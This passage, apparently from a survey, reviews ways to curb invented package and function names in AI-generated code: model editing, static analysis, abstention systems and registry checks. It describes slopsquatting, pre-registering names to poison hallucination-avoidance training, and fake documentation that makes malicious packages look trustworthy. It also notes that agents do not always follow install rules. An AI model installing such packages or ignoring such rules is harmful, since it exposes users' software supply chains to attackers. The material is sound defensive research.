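The software made replies take 1.07 to 1.28 times as long, adding between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds. Building the map of PyPI takes 4.4 seconds, but the software builds it in advance and then loads it in less than a tenth of a second. HumanEval scores did not change, which was expected because HumanEval asks for short functions and the software acts only on install commands.

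The guarantee does not cover agents or packages that a model writes into a requirements file. The list also has to be kept up to date, because the software would block any package published after the last update. An organisation could instead supply its own list of approved packages, which would make the restriction more useful for security.

Functions and parameters are harder to restrict because no complete list of them exists. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built a list from the documentation inside Python libraries and used it to restrict three small models. The share of answers with an invented feature fell in six of nine combinations of model and task set and rose in three. Fewer programs ran in seven of the nine, and the average time per answer rose from 22 to 35 seconds. When one model had to draw a horizontal stem plot, the restriction replaced a parameter that the researchers classed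 as imaginary with real ones, but the plot was still not horizontal.

### Changing the model's weights

Model editing changes a small part of a model instead of retraining all of it. The method in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* finds the five weight matrices that most affect how much more likely a model is to generate invented package names than real ones. It then trains small additions to these matrices on 50 requests to make real packages more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other behaviour the same.

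The researchers edited three open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested them on requests that had led the unedited model to invent a package in more than half of five attempts, so the starting rates are far higher than in ordinary use:

| Task | Mention-level rate before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages | 44% | 15% | 65% |
| Writing install commands | 33% | 22% | 34% |
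| Writing code | 26% | 23% | 13% |

The edit helped least with writing code, the task programmers are most likely to need. It took less than two minutes per model and changed HumanEval scores by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points. Any loss was far smaller than that from the 2024 fine-tuning.

The other methods in the study show that an edit can easily stop a model from inventing packages by breaking the model. After two of these edits, Llama 3.1 wrote install commands that contained neither invented nor real packages. When the researchers changed their own method so that it no longer aimed to make real packages more likely, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

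*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) automates a similar process. Its software searches for requests that lead the model to invent package names, varies those requests, and trains the model to avoid the names it invents. A name counts as invented if it is not in the registry. Churilov notes that an attacker can exploit this by registering a name beforehand, because the training then treats the attacker's package as real.

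### Checking code without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two popular Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, along with their own list of library features. The code came from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, all old by late-2026 standards. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs that contained library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks.

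A flag does not mean that the tool found the actual fault. The researchers examined 200 hallucinations from each of three task sets by hand. The results for Mypy and Pyright together were much weaker than the headline range suggests:

| Task set | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 57% | 38% | 77% |
| ODEX (short tasks with many libraries) | 19% | 4% | 71% |
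| BigCodeBench | 23% | 10% | 49% |

Python makes this difficult because the type of a value can depend on the data. Averaging one column of a table gives a different kind of object from averaging two, and a method that exists for one may not exist for the other. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the supposed hallucinations came from unclear tasks or broken tests.

Pyright also raised many false alarms. When it checked GPT-4's answers to BigCodeBench, only 34% of the programs it flagged failed, and it flagged 20% of all the programs that failed.

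The researchers then asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to repair programs that had failed. For GPT-4's answers to DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that was correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Giving o3-mini the report from Mypy or Pyright did not improve on this. On ODEX, invented features made up a larger share of errors after repair for most of the models, although this could be because other errors were easier to fix.

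### Declining from outside the model

Software can also decide when a model should decline a task, rather than relying on the model to express doubt. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRefuser, a system that has the model write 64 programs and 64 tests for a task. It discards tests that make many programs crash or give widely scattered results, since these probably use invalid inputs. It then groups programs that give the same outputs on the remaining tests, and declines the task if even the largest group is too small.

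The threshold comes from practice tasks with trustworthy tests. If c of n programs are correct, the chance that k programs picked at random are all wrong is

H = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers set k at 3 and the acceptable risk at 20%. With 64 programs, at least 27 must then be correct. A user who receives only one program for a task that just meets this standard would still have a 58% chance of getting a wrong one.

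CodeRefuser guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the average risk on new tasks stays below 20%, provided the new tasks resemble the practice tasks. Declined tasks count as having no risk, so a system that declined everything would also meet the guarantee. At the same level of risk, a system that declines fewer tasks is more useful. On one set of Python tasks, CodeRefuser declined about 30% with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, while a rule based on the model's token probabilities had to decline more than 80% to control the same risk.

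On HumanEval, 61% to 92% of CodeRefuser's refusals were justified, depending on which of four open models wrote the code. When the system instead asked the model whether its answers were consistent, the range was 18% to 78%. But CodeRefuser's published scores with Qwen2.5-Coder imply that it declined only about 43% of the HumanEval tasks it should have.

A model that makes the same mistake in most of its programs would pass the check, because the programs agree. Writing 64 programs and 64 tests for every request also takes a lot of computation. Because the study counted any incorrect program as a hallucination, it does not show how well the method detects invented packages or functions.

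### What a lookup cannot establish

A registry lookup takes little effort and is conclusive if the name is missing. A package that is listed can still be the wrong one, as with `tabula`, or malicious. Spracklen and colleagues reject filtering by a list of existing packages because slopsquatting puts the invented name on the list. They consider a list of popular, trusted packages more effective, but say it is blunt and needs constant updating.

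Looking at a package's page may not show whether it is safe either. Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can write convincing instructions, fake documentation and a GitHub project that resembles a real one. They recommend that a person approve every new package. Software can also judge packages by features such as download rank and number of maintainers. Raj and Sahu point out that a second model asked to check the first one's recommendation may share its mistakes, particularly if the two are closely related.

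No lookup catches a factual hallucination, such as a false comment on working code, because every name in the program can be real.

### Comparing lookups with wording

None of these studies tested a plain instruction such as "do not guess" against retrieval or a registry lookup. Self-review is the closest substitute, because it uses only prompts and the model's own knowledge, though it takes several rounds. Four studies tested it beside retrieval on the same requests:

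| Study | No remedy | Self-review | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues, two models | 21.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, eight models | 29.7% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| *PackMonitor*, five models | 5.7% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, three Rust models | 20.4% | 17.8% | 19.6% |

These are averages of mention-level rates. Retrieval did much better in two studies and slightly worse in the other two. The Rust result is a poor test of retrieval because nearly half of the names counted as invented in that study came from inside real software, and a list of packages would not correct those. Self-review lowered the average in all four studies, but never by more than about a quarter.

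All of these models were small and open. A leading model invents far fewer packages, so neither remedy could remove as many, and a poor index might cause more errors than it prevents.

In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, having GPT-4o-mini confirm its packages and rewrite the code helped more than a single cautionary prompt. The experiment did not include a registry lookup.

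Ashik and colleagues found that supplied documentation helped more with functions and parameters than instructions to reason and check, but they did not test those instructions without documentation. No comparison seems possible for declining to write code, because Rathnasuriya and Yang gave no rates for their "I don't know" prompt.

### What wording can add to a check

Several of these remedies depend on instructions to the model. In self-review, the model is told to judge its packages and then avoid the ones it rejected. A programmer could replace the model's judgment with a registry check by looking up each name, telling the chatbot which ones do not exist, and asking for a version without them.

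An agent with web access or a command line can do the lookup itself if instructed to. OpenAI and Anthropic already recommend similar rules for reading files. A rule for packages could require the agent to look up any new package name on the registry before installing it, and to ask the user before adding a package the project does not already use. Agents do not always follow such rules, so software that checks every install command is more dependable than an instruction to check.

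The agent also needs a way to handle failed lookups. Matter's experiments suggest telling it explicitly not to write a substitute and giving it a tool for reporting that the package is unavailable.
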